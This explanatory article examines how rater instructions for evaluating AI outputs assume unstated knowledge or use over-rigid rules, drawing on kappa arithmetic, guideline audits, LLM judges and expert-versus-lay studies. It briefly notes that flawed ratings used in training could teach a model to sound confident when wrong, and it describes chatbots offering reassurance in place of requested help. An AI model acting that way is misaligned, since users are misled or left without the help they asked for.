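# Unstated prior knowledge and over-rigid wording in instructions for human evaluators of AI outputs

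## What evaluation instructions do and how often they are flawed

Evaluation instructions are the written directions that people follow when they rate an AI system's output. In an invented example, a company tells people who rate chatbot answers, "Score each answer from 1 to 5 for calibration. Take off one point for every claim without a citation."

The instruction has two faults. Calibration is a technical term for how well an answer's confidence matches its chance of being right, and an evaluator who doesn't know the term might reasonably guess that it means "accuracy" or "balance". The citation rule is easy to understand but doesn't suit every answer. A birthday poem needs no citations, and a factual answer with six uncited claims would score minus one on a scale whose lowest point is 1.

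The word "calibration" is a case of unstated prior knowledge, where instructions depend on knowledge of a subject, tool, term or convention but do not supply it. The citation rule is a case of over-rigid wording, which fixes criteria, steps or answers so tightly that they do not fit some items. An item is one thing to rate, such as a chatbot answer together with its prompt. A criterion is a quality to judge, such as factual accuracy or coherence. Raters do the judging, though many research papers call them annotators and call their instructions a guideline.

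A full set of instructions covers the task, the criteria, the rating scale, the procedure and usually some examples. The scheme for grading dataset documentation in *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025) similarly checks for instructions, scoring rubrics and examples. Ruan, Wang and Wan (2024), in *Defining and Detecting Vulnerability in Human Evaluation Guidelines*, collected 227 sets of instructions from research papers and found that they averaged about 248 words, roughly half a page. Industrial instructions can be much longer. In interviews for *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025), which covers the related task of labelling data for systems that detect pedestrians and other objects, one expert complained that annotators "should not have to read 140 pages to understand the guidelines". Another described guidelines that never specified which pedestrians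 counted as "relevant". Adding text is the obvious way to supply missing knowledge, but it also tends to add rules, so a writer who fixes one fault can easily introduce the other.

### What depends on the ratings

The most familiar use of human ratings is to compare models. Automatic scores work poorly on long, free-form text, where a good answer can take many forms, so researchers ask people which system did better. They usually ask only a few people. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 284 conference papers from 2024 and 2025 in which people had rated longer machine-written texts. Among the papers that reported the figures, the median was three raters and 170 rated samples. If all three raters rate every sample, one who misreads a criterion supplies a third of the data.

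Ratings are also used to train models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare or score a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and developers then train the first model to produce outputs that the second model scores highly. Ruan and colleagues say that text-davinci-003, a language model they used in their experiments, was trained this way. A flaw in the instructions can therefore affect how the trained model behaves. If raters had taken a point off every poem for its missing citations, the model could well have started to put citations in poems.

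A newer use is checking LLM judges, large language models that rate outputs in place of people. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, analysed 3,334 papers on text generation from 2020 to 2025. Before 2023, fewer than 1 percent used an LLM judge. In 2025, 46 percent used one and 43 percent used human evaluation, but only 16 percent of that year's papers explicitly checked the judge against human ratings. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, observes that researchers who replace people with a judge typically justify doing so by citing a figure for how closely the two agree.

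The human raters limit how good that figure can be. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), three volunteers from the research team's own lab scored a sample of submissions for each task, using the same rubrics as the LLM judge. The judge agreed with them about as well as they agreed with one another. The paper argues that human agreement is the practical ceiling, since a judge can't be expected to agree with raters more than they agree among themselves. This reasoning is sensible, but bad instructions lower the ceiling. When three raters disagree only because no one told them what a criterion means, a mediocre judge can match their level of agreement and pass the test.

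### Agreement and validity

Inter-rater agreement is how often raters give the same item the same rating. The raw percentage flatters them, because two people who answered at random would still coincide some of the time. Cohen's kappa, the commonest correction for two raters, takes out the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

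Expected agreement is the share of items on which the two raters would agree by chance, given how often each uses each answer. Kappa is 1 when they always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than expected by chance.

Suppose two raters answer yes or no to the question "Is this answer factually accurate?" for 100 items. They agree on 80 items, and each says yes to 70. By chance, both would say yes to 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 of the items and no to 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Expected agreement is therefore 0.58, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.22 / 0.42, or about 0.52. This means the raters' agreement is a little over halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

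The same 80 percent agreement would give a kappa of about −0.11, slightly below chance, if each rater had said yes to 90 of the 100 items, because expected agreement would then be 0.82. This matters for AI outputs because most answers from a good model are acceptable, so raters say yes nearly all the time. Mei and colleagues saw a milder form of this effect when they trained people to read papers for their survey. The readers agreed 81 percent of the time on yes/no questions, which gave a kappa of 0.51. By the usual convention, a kappa from 0.41 to 0.60 is moderate and one from 0.61 to 0.80 is substantial. Krippendorff's alpha, the other common measure in this literature, also corrects for chance agreement, and it can handle more than two raters and missing data.

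High agreement between raters does not establish that their ratings are valid, meaning that they measure the quality the researcher wanted to measure. Two raters who follow the citation rule to the letter will agree almost perfectly, because they only have to count, and both will give the birthday poem's uncited lines a poor mark for calibration. Two raters who both think calibration means accuracy may also have an excellent kappa, even though they have rated the wrong quality.

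Over-rigid wording can raise agreement between evaluators while making their ratings less valid, so it is hard to detect from agreement scores alone. Unstated prior knowledge is more likely to lower agreement, because evaluators who have to guess tend to guess differently, but it doesn't show up in the scores when they all make the same guess.

Low agreement is also ambiguous. Mei and colleagues point out that it can come from real subjectivity in the task as well as from unclear instructions or labels, and they do not treat a reported agreement figure as sufficient evidence of quality. Two attentive readers can disagree about which of two stories is more moving, and the instructions should not be rewritten to prevent that. To find out which cause explains a kappa of 0.4, someone has to read the instructions and the disputed items.

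### The audit of published instructions

Ruan and colleagues at Peking University collected 227 sets of instructions for human evaluators. They started with 3,233 papers from 2020 to 2022 at ACL, EMNLP and NAACL, three leading conferences on language processing. A search for "human evaluation" and "manual assessment" picked out 677 papers, and a second search for words such as "guideline", "questionnaire" and "screenshot" narrowed these to 319 that might contain instructions. The team then checked the 319 by hand for papers on text generation and found 202 that included their instructions, or 29.84 percent of the 677. Some papers contained more than one set. Summarization was the most frequent task, followed by dialogue, question answering and machine translation.

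From these texts, and from others that they had a language model write, they drew up eight categories of flaw:

- **Ethical Issues:** no thought for privacy, cultural sensitivity, accessibility or misuse of the results.
- **Unconscious Bias:** wording that favours or disadvantages certain results.
- **Ambiguous Definition:** a description of the task that allows several readings.
- **Unclear Rating:** no standard for the criteria, or no meaning for the points on the scale.
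- **Edge Cases:** no directions for unusual items that fit none of the categories.
- **Prior Knowledge:** a need for background that raters may not have.
- **Inflexible Instructions:** needless complexity or rigidity.
- **Others:** anything else, such as a text that breaks off unfinished.

The definition of Prior Knowledge covers instructions that "assume that evaluators have certain background knowledge" or are already familiar with "a specific subject matter, tool, or principle". This is close to unstated prior knowledge as defined above.

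The Inflexible Instructions category is a looser fit. Its definition requires instructions to be "unnecessarily complex or rigid", making them hard for evaluators to follow and "incapable of adjusting to variations in data or ...". But complexity and rigidity are different problems. A long, tangled text may leave raters plenty of freedom, while the citation rule is rigid despite being only ten words long. The category also overlaps with others. When raters must rank two summaries and cannot call them equal, Ruan and colleagues file the flaw under Edge Cases, although it could equally be described as an answer format that does not fit the item.

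Four college students applied the labels. They were native speakers of Chinese with certificates in English, and their average age was about 24. After an online training session, they had to score at least 80 percent against the researchers' own labels on a test of ten sets of instructions. Two students labelled each text independently, and a third decided when they disagreed. The researchers also inspected each day's work and made a student redo the whole day's batch if accuracy fell below 80 percent. Since one text could carry several labels, the researchers computed kappa for each label separately and took the mean. The mean for the published instructions was 0.722, which indicates substantial agreement.

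The students found at least one flaw in 175 of the 227 published instructions (77.09 percent). The most common flaws were Ambiguous Definition and Unclear Rating.

Prior Knowledge and Inflexible Instructions were rarer, and Ruan and colleagues' tests of automatic flaw detectors allow a rough estimate of how rare. One language model scored exactly as a detector would if it never applied the Prior Knowledge label, and it was right 88 percent of the time, so about 12 percent of the texts must have had that label. Another model did no better than chance at telling texts with inflexible instructions from sound ones but was right 97 percent of the time, so at most about 3 percent had that flaw. The same arithmetic gives about 15 percent for Edge Cases. These estimates come from rounded scores and could be off by a few points. They also combine the 227 published texts with 239 written by a language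 model. The published texts had more trouble with prior knowledge and less with inflexibility, so their shares should be somewhat above 12 percent for Prior Knowledge and below 3 percent for Inflexible Instructions.

### Weaknesses of the count

The students' findings don't show that over-rigid wording is rare, because the students read the instructions without the items. A rule such as "take off one point for every claim without a citation" can look clear and even admirable until a rater has to apply it to a poem.

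One set of instructions that Ruan and colleagues reproduce in full is strong evidence of the undercount. Joongwon Kim and colleagues used it in a 2021 study of how to split long sentences. Raters scored each rewritten text from 0 to 100, using a table that deducted 60 to 70 points for significant errors of meaning in two sentences and 50 to 60 for significant errors of grammar in two. A text with both problems would lose at least 110 points, which is more than the maximum score. The final labels for these instructions are Ambiguous Definition and Unclear Rating, but not Inflexible Instructions.

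Whether the Prior Knowledge label applies depends on who the raters were. In one example from the students' own instructions, a request to judge two translations does not count as assuming prior knowledge, because the raters can be expected to read both languages. That is reasonable, but it is an assumption about the raters that cannot be drawn from the text alone. Instructions that use a technical term without explaining it are flawed for a general crowd but fine for specialists. Some research teams will also have explained the term in a training session that the published text doesn't mention. The audit could therefore have overcounted this flaw, and no one can say by how much without knowing what the original raters knew.

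The kappa of 0.722 shows that the scheme is teachable, since students who must match the researchers' labels to qualify, and redo their work when they stray, will learn to apply the categories as the researchers do. Ruan and colleagues did not test the labels' validity, meaning whether they pick out instructions that actually mislead raters. Nobody rated anything with the flawed instructions and then again with sound ones. The headline figure also gives every flaw the same weight, so a text that doesn't mention privacy counts as flawed just as one that never explains the task does. Few writers could avoid all eight types of flaw in 248 words.

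Ruan and colleagues offer some evidence that flawed instructions do harm. They gathered the agreement figures reported in the original papers and found that, in general, agreement was lower when the instructions had more flaws. But they give no correlation and illustrate the pattern with only two papers. Annotators reached a kappa of 0.807 with the flawless instructions from Chao Jiang and colleagues (2020), and values between 0.50 and 0.64 with instructions from Shamik Roy and colleagues (2021), which had three flaws. The first paper is about matching up sentences in text simplification and the second is about moral framing in political tweets, so neither seems to be a clear case of rating AI outputs. The comparison is compatible with the claim but does very little to support it, because people would agree more readily on matching sentences than on the morality of a tweet even if both sets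 of instructions were flawless.

The papers in Ruan and colleagues' sample date from 2020 to 2022, and the systems in them mostly did one narrow job, such as summarizing or translating. A rater today may get a poem, a tax question and a piece of code within the same hour. With such a mixture, a fixed rule is more likely to give the wrong result somewhere, and raters are more likely to meet a subject they do not know. Both faults should therefore matter more now than they did in the sample, though this is an inference and no one has measured it. The audit also could not examine unpublished instructions, which were the majority.

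### Later audits

Two larger surveys appeared in June 2026, and both cover what authors report, not how well the instructions are worded. Mei and colleagues found some form of task instructions in about 52 percent of their 284 papers, counting any information at all, whether or not it was adequate. This figure is not comparable with Ruan and colleagues' 30 percent, so the difference is not evidence of progress. Mei and colleagues looked only at longer texts and applied a lenient test. Ruan and colleagues took their 677 papers from a keyword search and then counted published instructions only for text generation. A paper on another task that published its instructions therefore seems to have been counted as if it had not, so the 30 percent is probably too low.

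*Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) is broader, covering 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025. Many of these tasks involve labelling data rather than rating AI outputs. Reporting improved over the period, but authors still often left out how they trained annotators, how well the annotators agreed and how disagreements were resolved. These omissions were worst in studies that evaluate models.

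Even with sound instructions, an experiment can be flawed in other ways. *Common Flaws in Running Human Evaluation Experiments in NLP* (Thomson, Reiter and Belz, 2024) reports that when the three researchers and others set out to repeat a systematically chosen group of human evaluations, they found flaws in every experiment. These included code that loaded the wrong system's outputs, ad hoc exclusion of participants and mistakes in the reported numbers.

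No one appears to have repeated Ruan and colleagues' analysis of the instructions' wording on newer papers. The effort required may be part of the reason. Mei and colleagues tried to automate their survey with a language model, but on the yes/no question of whether a paper includes task instructions, it matched the human readers only half the time, no better than chance. Kunilovskaya and colleagues got better results with a newer model, whose answers agreed with their settled labels (alpha 0.606) about as well as their human annotators agreed with one another (0.585). Finding and collecting published instructions probably takes little effort now, but judging them still requires someone who knows what the raters knew and what items they had in front of them.

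## How instructions come to assume knowledge that raters lack

Instructions that work for specialists can fail with a general crowd of raters, who may lack any of several kinds of knowledge that the instructions assume. A glossary that supplies one kind won't make up for the lack of another.

### What raters may not know

The most obvious gap is in raters' knowledge of the answer's subject. Suppose a chatbot tells a user who takes the blood thinner warfarin that ibuprofen is fine for a headache. Taking the two together raises the risk of serious bleeding, but the answer may be polite, clear and well organised. An instruction to "rate accuracy from 1 to 5" will not help a rater who has never heard of the interaction to spot the error.

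Raters can also misread terms in the criteria, especially terms that look like everyday words. For a system that answers questions from a set of documents, "groundedness" usually means that the documents support every claim. A rater could easily take it to mean truth. If an answer mentions that Canberra is the capital of Australia and none of the documents do, the claim is true but ungrounded, so the two readings lead to opposite ratings. Some raters will ask what an unfamiliar term like "calibration" means, but they are less likely to ask about "grounded", "helpful" or "coherent" because they already know everyday meanings for those words.

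Instructions sometimes assume that raters know how to use the rating tool. To illustrate their Prior Knowledge category, Ruan and colleagues invented instructions that send raters to an annotation program called Doccano without explaining how to use it. They suggest promising training and linking to the program's website. But a tool can also mislead raters who think they understand it. For example, a rating page might show a chatbot's latest reply and hide the earlier conversation behind a small arrow. A rater who misses the arrow may mark the reply down for ignoring a request that the user withdrew two messages earlier.

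Raters may also know too little about the people who use the system. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024), Tong Mu and colleagues at OpenAI describe one of their experiments, in which annotators ranked possible responses to requests about self-harm. Some favoured responses that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which would not have helped users in other regions. Mu and colleagues attribute this to annotators falling back on personal biases when they lack precise instructions. They add that fixing such problems often means relabelling the data or collecting more.

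"Bias" may not be quite the right word here. The annotators presumably knew that a US hotline is of little use to someone in Brazil, but they seem not to have known, or to have lost sight of, the fact that people write to the product from all over the world. Clinical training would not have taught them this, but one sentence in the instructions might have. That sentence would need careful wording, since a flat ban on US hotline numbers would penalise the right answer to a user who mentions living in Ohio. Mu and colleagues mention the case only in passing and do not count the affected rankings, so it shows that the problem occurs but not how often.

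The last kind of gap is a convention the project team agreed on in conversation and never wrote down. A team might decide in a meeting that a chatbot should get 4 out of 5 for helpfulness when it declines a dangerous request and offers a safe alternative. Raters who join a month later see only the instruction "rate helpfulness from 1 to 5".

An expert in the subject may still not know such conventions. Kim, Islamaj and colleagues (2025), in *Repurposing Annotation Guidelines to Instruct LLM Annotators*, had a language model mark disease names in medical abstracts, which is a labelling task rather than a rating of AI outputs. The model often made mistakes on the word "tumor". Leaving it unmarked is medically defensible, because a tumor is a mass of tissue and could count as a symptom. The project's original annotators marked it because they followed a standard medical vocabulary that lists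 "tumor" and "cancer" as synonyms. The vocabulary's developers had also already used MD for muscular dystrophy, so they abbreviated myotonic dystrophy as DM, which many doctors would read as diabetes mellitus. A good physician new to the project could make the same mistakes as the model.

### Why writers overlook the gaps

People who know something tend to overestimate how much of it others know or can work out. The economists Colin Camerer, George Loewenstein and Martin Weber named this the curse of knowledge in a 1989 paper. They gave one group financial information about real companies and asked them to predict the companies' 1980 earnings. Other participants received the same information along with the actual earnings, and then traded assets whose payoff depended on what the uninformed group had predicted. The traders had an incentive to ignore the actual earnings but could not fully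 do so, and their estimates of the predictions leaned towards the true figures. Market trading reduced the bias by about half compared with individual judgements.

Elizabeth Newton's 1990 doctoral research at Stanford is the best-known demonstration of how hard it is to set aside what one knows. Newton asked people to tap the rhythm of a familiar song on a table while a listener tried to name it. The tappers expected listeners to succeed about half the time, but listeners named only 3 of 120 songs (2.5 percent). The tappers could hear the tune in their heads and found it hard to imagine hearing only the knocks.

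Someone who writes "rate the groundedness of the answer" is in a similar position to Newton's tappers, though the effect is probably smaller than in Newton's study. Tapping removes nearly everything that identifies a song, while written instructions can convey a lot, and raters can usually reread them.

In a 1999 study, Pamela Hinds asked people with different amounts of experience to predict how long beginners would need for a task with a mobile phone. The experts underestimated the time, so their predictions were worse than those of people with intermediate experience. Techniques meant to correct this bias did little to help the experts. If this holds for evaluation instructions, telling an expert to "think like a beginner" will achieve little, and a rater who learned the task last month may be a better critic of the draft instructions than the person who designed the task.

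None of these experiments involved instructions for raters. They make it plausible that writers overlook gaps, but they cannot show how much this bias contributes to the problems in evaluation instructions, since haste and word limits would produce some of the same omissions.

The way projects train their raters probably preserves the gaps in their instructions. Kim and colleagues describe the usual routine, in which trainees label sample texts and the organisers compare the results with the correct labels to find what the trainees have misunderstood. The trainees learn from the corrections, but unless someone also revises the written guidelines, only the people who attended gain the missing knowledge. People need practice in applying even perfectly clear rules, so Kim and colleagues go too far in arguing that the need for training at all reveals deficiencies in the guidelines. But a team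 whose first raters were all trained can easily believe that its guidelines work without ever having seen anyone use them without training.

Colleagues who review a draft are unlikely to catch these gaps either, because they sat in the same meetings and have the same background knowledge. The writer also can't count on raters to point the gaps out. A rater who thinks "groundedness" means truth doesn't realize there is anything to ask, and a rater who is paid by the item loses money by stopping to ask a question.

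### What raters do when they meet a gap

Some raters make a new guess each time, while others settle on their own definition and apply it consistently. How the second group affects agreement depends on whether their definitions match.

Suppose two raters must say whether each of 100 answers is grounded in the documents. For 60 answers the verdict is obvious, with 30 grounded and 30 not, and both raters get these right. The other 40 contain claims that are true but that the documents do not support, so the correct verdict is "no". Kappa then depends on how the raters handle those 40:

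| How the raters treat the 40 answers | Raw agreement | Kappa | Wrong ratings out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both think groundedness means truth | 100% | 1.00 | 80 |
| Both guess at random | 80% | 0.60 | 40 |
| One thinks it means truth, the other knows the correct meaning | 60% | 0.31 | 40 |

The worst of the three sets of ratings has a perfect kappa, so a researcher who saw only the agreement scores would keep it and discard the other two. The pair with the lowest kappa includes a rater who made no mistakes.

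Raters are likely to make the same wrong guess whenever a word has a strong everyday meaning or they have similar backgrounds. In the hotline case, if all the raters had lived in the United States, almost all of them might have given the same wrong answer.

When raters cannot judge the substance of an answer, they may judge how it reads instead. Someone who doesn't know about warfarin can still see that one reply is fluent and confident and another is hesitant. Most raters notice the same things, so this habit should increase agreement among them. It is especially risky with language models, which can write just as fluently when they are wrong. If developers then train a model on the ratings, they reward it for sounding confident.

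Looking up the missing knowledge is often the best response, but it can lower the agreement score. If one of three raters checks a drug interaction and disagrees with the two who didn't, a majority vote discards the only informed rating. Raters may also consult sources that contradict each other. If they all ask the same chatbot, they may all repeat its mistake and agree perfectly. A long time spent on an item sometimes shows that the rater looked something up, but it could equally mean that the answer was long or the rater took a break.

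If the interface lets raters skip items, the gaps are visible in the data, but the agreement score can still hide the raters' confusion. When raters skip the items they don't understand, Krippendorff's alpha covers only the easier ones and may well rise. If the interface doesn't allow skipping, raters may choose the middle of the scale instead, and those who do will also agree with one another.

To detect errors that raters share, someone needs to compare the ratings with those of a person who has the missing knowledge, or ask the raters what they thought the criterion meant.

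In *Let Guidelines Guide You*, Ruggeri, Misino and colleagues (2024) argue that when annotators label texts for things like hate speech, the labels alone cannot show whether they followed the guidelines or used their own criteria. They propose having annotators record which of the written definitions applies to each text, and deriving the label from that choice. This should make it easier to spot an annotator who relies on a rule that isn't in the guidelines, but it would not expose one who picks the right definition and misunderstands a word in it.

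### The credit-claiming codebook

One example of instructions that may rely on unwritten conventions comes from political science, where people call raters "coders" and their instructions a "codebook". Tai and Li (2026), in *When F1 Is Not Enough*, discuss a codebook that Tom Hunter developed to study how national leaders talk about European Union summits. Coders decide whether each statement claims credit for the leader's own country, shares credit with the EU or other governments, shifts blame, or merely describes. After several rounds of training and codebook revision, Hunter's coders reached an alpha, a measure of agreement, of 0.78. Tai and Li write that independent coders who used the released codebook reached only about 0.43. They suggest that some of the boundaries between categories may depend on training, discussion or conventions that can't be fully recovered from the text.

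Descriptive statements make up 60.5 percent of the collection. If the other three categories were equally common and the coders used all four at these rates, they would agree by chance on about 42 percent of statements. An alpha of 0.78 would then mean that they agreed on about 87 percent of statements, and an alpha of 0.43 would mean about 67 percent. Someone who labeled every statement Descriptive would match the original labels 60.5 percent of the time.

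Most likely, 0.78 measures how well trained people agreed with one another, and 0.43 measures how well an untrained language model agreed with the labels those people produced. Tai and Li take the 0.43 from a study by Eddie Yang and three co-authors, and their own appendix describes that study's benchmark as a language model's agreement with the original labels. Eddie Yang (2025), summarising the research online, also describes comparisons between language models and the original annotations and mentions no new human coders. The 0.43 is therefore probably not the near-perfect demonstration of unstated prior knowledge that it would be if it came from people.

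The disagreement could have many causes besides missing conventions. The models may have misapplied clear rules. Yang reports that the models' agreement with the original labels was low across the studies, and that adding a few labelled examples to the prompt improved reliability only marginally. If the examples conveyed some of the missing conventions, this suggests that part of the difficulty lay with the models. The original labels could also contain mistakes, which would lower the score of a model that didn't repeat them.

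Alpha also depends on how the statements are spread across the four categories. On a sample with equal numbers in each, the same 67 percent agreement would give an alpha of about 0.56. If Hunter's team measured its reliability on a more balanced sample than the full collection, that balance would account for some of the difference between 0.78 and 0.43.

The higher figure also calls for some caution. Hunter's data, more than 6,000 statements, first appeared in a doctoral thesis, *Home Style* (2021). The thesis thanks six research assistants, many of them Hunter's students. If these assistants did the coding, they could ask the person who invented the categories whenever they were unsure. This is a sensible way to run a project, but coders who learn together can also pick up shared habits that have little to do with the concept. Some of the 0.78 may reflect those habits.

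The codebook's wording is better evidence of missing knowledge. Tai and Li examined it after using a language model's errors to find the weak spots. One clarification lists statements that Europe "must" or "should" do something as Descriptive, but guidance elsewhere allows credit for future actions. A leader who declares that "Europe should adopt the plan our government has put forward" therefore fits two categories. The codebook also has no rule for a statement that credits the same success to both the leader's own government and the EU. Coders must have met such statements regularly and handled them somehow, but a newcomer with only the released text has to guess how.

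Fixing the "must" and "should" rule helped a little when Tai and Li tested the change on 321 new statements with the model Llama-3.3-70B. They measured F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a model misses statements that belong in a category or includes ones that don't. Average F1 across the four categories rose from 0.651 to 0.679, and F1 for credit-sharing rose from 0.589 to 0.653. A rule for jointly shared credit improved one model's results on that category and worsened another's. These changes are small next to the drop in alpha from 0.78 to 0.43, although F1 and alpha are different measures and the two fixes may not cover everything the original coders knew.

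A test of how much the conventions mattered would give new human coders the released codebook, with no training, and have them label the same statements that Hunter's team used to measure reliability. Tai and Li say that a trial with independent human coders would be a stronger test of their revisions. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) comes close to this design. Its three authors, all PhD students with training in political science, labelled texts from published studies without discussing hard cases or looking anything up. But they worked from codebooks they had assembled from the descriptions in the original articles, partly because so few original codebooks are public. If coders disagree under those conditions, the missing rule may have been in the original codebook but left out of the article.

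## When an explanation is enough and when expert raters are needed

Once someone notices that an unwritten rule is missing from the instructions, a colleague can usually write it down in a sentence or two. But a pharmacist's knowledge of drug interactions takes years to acquire, and longer instructions won't teach it to a rater in an afternoon.

A project can tell which problem it has by taking a wrong rating, writing the sentence that would have prevented it, and counting how many other items that sentence would settle. In the hotline case, "our users live all over the world, so check that the number works where this user is likely to be" would help with every answer that gives a phone number. "Ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding in people who take warfarin" would settle only the answers about those two drugs. The next answer might be about lithium, or a child's dose of paracetamol, and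 would need its own sentence. If new answers keep needing new sentences, the project needs a pharmacist to rate them.

Writers can misjudge whether an explanation is enough, so a small trial is worth running. In the trial, a few people without the background read the explanation and rate answers that weren't among its examples. Two specialists rate the same answers, because specialists disagree too. If the newcomers' ratings match the first specialist's about as well as the second specialist's do, the explanation is enough. The trial should include wrong answers that read well, because lay raters are most likely to miss those.

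Expert knowledge can also go into the items instead of the instructions. A pharmacist could note on the warfarin question that a safe answer must warn against ibuprofen, and almost anyone could then check an answer for that warning. The project pays for the pharmacist's time once per question instead of once per rating. But a lay rater working from the note will still miss any mistake the pharmacist didn't foresee.

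### Longer text and pictures in surgical images

Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues (2022) ran a large experiment on how much instructions can teach. In *Labeling instructions matter in biomedical image analysis*, they had people outline the surgical instruments in still frames from videos of keyhole surgery. The participants labeled images rather than rating AI outputs, but the question of what to put in the instructions is the same.

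The team wrote three versions of the instructions. The shortest had 168 words and covered only common cases. The second had 446 words and added fuller descriptions, counterexamples and uncommon cases, all in text. The third had 961 words and added pictures and more rare cases. The annotators were 156 full-time employees of four labelling companies and 708 crowdworkers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each person saw only one version, and the team answered no questions about the content. The four companies and Mechanical Turk each annotated the same 234 frames four times per version, producing 14,040 annotated images in total.

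Rädsch and colleagues scored each outline with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the area shared by the annotator's outline and the correct one, divided by the sum of their areas. Scores range from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. The team counted a score of 0 as a severe error, which typically means the annotator missed the instrument or outlined something else.

The longer text brought no measurable gain. At the median provider, severe errors rose by 0.4 percent, with results ranging from a 31.7 percent fall to a 14.8 percent rise. The median Dice score did not change, and the team found no significant difference between the two text-only versions in its statistical model. Yet in a separate survey, 298 professional annotators tended to say that comprehensive text improves their work, so raters' opinions of a set of instructions are a poor substitute for a test.

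Annotators at every provider made fewer severe errors with the illustrated version than with the longer text. The median reduction was 34.4 percent for the companies, and crowdworkers made 13.6 percent fewer. Most of the improvement came on difficult frames, such as those with poor lighting or crossed instruments. The pictures did not significantly affect how well annotators outlined an instrument once they had found it, so people seem to have learned from them what to look for.

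The pictures may not explain all of the improvement, because the illustrated version also had more than twice as many words as the version before it. The first batch of extra text made no difference, so the pictures are the more likely cause, but the second batch may have been more useful. The experiment also used only one set of images.

The professionals did much better than the crowdworkers whichever instructions they had. With the shortest text, the median company made 307 severe errors and the crowdworkers made 549. Even if longer text had helped the crowdworkers as much as it helped the provider that improved most, they would still have made about 324 severe errors with the pictures, more than the median company made with 168 words. The professionals were full-time labellers, not doctors, so medical training doesn't explain the gap. Practice, pay, care or the different software that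 the crowdworkers used might explain it. The labelling company understand.ai also supplied annotations and part of the funding, and Rädsch had worked there, so this comparison calls for more caution than the one between instructions.

Rädsch and colleagues suggest that projects may often need medical knowledge only to write the instructions, not to label. That is plausible for outlining instruments, which a layperson can recognise after seeing a few, but much less so for judging whether a chatbot's treatment advice is safe.

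For text outputs, the nearest equivalent of a picture is probably a real answer shown with its score and the reason for that score. Raters may learn more about coherence from two incoherent answers than from another paragraph of definition. The surgical study doesn't test this, and the advantage of examples could be smaller for text, since a bad paragraph is easier to describe in words than a blurred instrument.

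### Lay raters and goal displacement

In *When Empathy Misses the Goal*, Ariel and Laban (2026) tried to teach lay raters a new concept, "goal displacement", with written instructions alone. Goal displacement happens when a chatbot offers warmth instead of the help the user asked for. For example, someone who has lost a job and asks what to do first may get several sentences about taking time to heal and nothing about claiming unemployment benefits.

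Raters scored each answer from 0 to 3 on up to three measures: how far it advanced the user's stated goal, how well it dealt with any hard constraint (such as an age limit that rules the plan out), and how much reassurance had displaced useful content. The rubric includes a deletion test for the last measure, in which raters mentally remove every purely supportive sentence. The displacement score is 0 or 1 if a solid answer remains, and 3 if almost nothing does.

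The two authors, Ariel and Laban, scored all 4,134 answers. They then had 191 of the answers scored by two people recruited through Prolific, a website where researchers pay members of the public to take part in studies. The recruits got the exact wording for each point on each scale, four worked examples and a comprehension check. Ariel and Laban measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which penalises larger disagreements more. On these scales, a three-point difference counts nine times as much as a one-point difference.

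| Weighted kappa on the same items | Goal | Constraint | Displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two recruits with each other | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| The recruits' average with the authors' average | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| The two authors with each other | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.82 |

The explanation was enough by the standard suggested above, because the recruits agreed with the authors about as well as the authors agreed with each other. Averaging two people's scores removes some of their individual errors, but the recruits' separate kappas with the authors were still between 0.77 and 0.90. Ariel and Laban had also chosen the 191 answers so that about half showed displacement, which makes a high kappa easier to reach than in the full set, where most answers showed none.

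This task was easier to teach than drug safety, partly because a rater can see from the text whether anything useful survives the deletion test, without knowing whether the advice is correct. Ariel and Laban say that a low displacement score does not mean the advice was right. The full rubric also lists the hard constraints for each scenario and tells raters not to look for others. If the recruits had those lists, someone else had already done the part that requires knowledge of tax, medicine or aviation rules.

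The recruits may also have understood the idea before anyone explained it. For each response, they also answered the plain question "Did the chatbot prioritise being nice over being useful?" They agreed on 172 of the 191 answers. Each said yes about 27 percent of the time, so the ordinary kappa is about 0.75. But they had already studied the rubric, so their agreement isn't a clean measure of what people notice without being taught.

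No comparison group rated the answers without the instructions. The closest comparison is a question that asked the same two recruits how helpful each answer was, with labels for the four points but no detailed definition. Those ratings correlated at only 0.42 with the authors' goal scores. Helpfulness and progress towards a stated goal are different qualities, and correlation is a different measure from kappa, so this doesn't show how much the definitions improved the scores. It does suggest that instructions have to define progress towards a goal if that is the quality raters are meant to score.

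For at least one example in the full rubric, an explanation would not prepare lay raters to judge other cases. A user has had chest pain for three days, and it gets worse when they lie down. The chatbot advises seeing a doctor and trying not to worry. The goal score is 1, partly because the answer ignores the effect of lying down, which points towards inflammation around the heart or acid reflux. A lay rater who reads this example learns what that symptom can mean, but won't know which detail matters when another user describes a swollen calf.

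The authors had a similar disagreement. One, who has a clinical background, scored an answer 0 for the goal because it ignored a constraint in a medical scenario, and a training plan that overlooks a patient's diabetes could do harm. The other, a behavioural scientist, gave it 2 because it contained steps the user could act on. They added a rule that advice which ignores a binding constraint can score at most 1, and their scores moved to 0 and 1. This one-sentence rule was enough to share the clinician's verdict, but it would not help a rater who didn't know that diabetes changes what exercise is safe, which is why the list of constraints matters.

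### Experts and non-experts compared

Some early evidence against relying on lay raters came from machine translation. In 2021 Markus Freitag and colleagues at Google had professional translators mark the errors in translations that crowdworkers had already scored. The professionals ranked the systems quite differently from the crowdworkers and clearly preferred human translations to machine ones. Translation systems have changed so much since then that the result is now mainly of historical interest.

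*LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) found a similar gap when comparing crowdworkers' median ratings of summaries with experts' ratings on four criteria. For consistency, which usually means that the summary says nothing its source doesn't support, the crowd's agreement (alpha) with the experts was −0.35, while an LLM judge, Gemma 3, reached 0.65. The crowd also failed to separate the four criteria, which suggests that many workers rated each one by their general impression of the summary.

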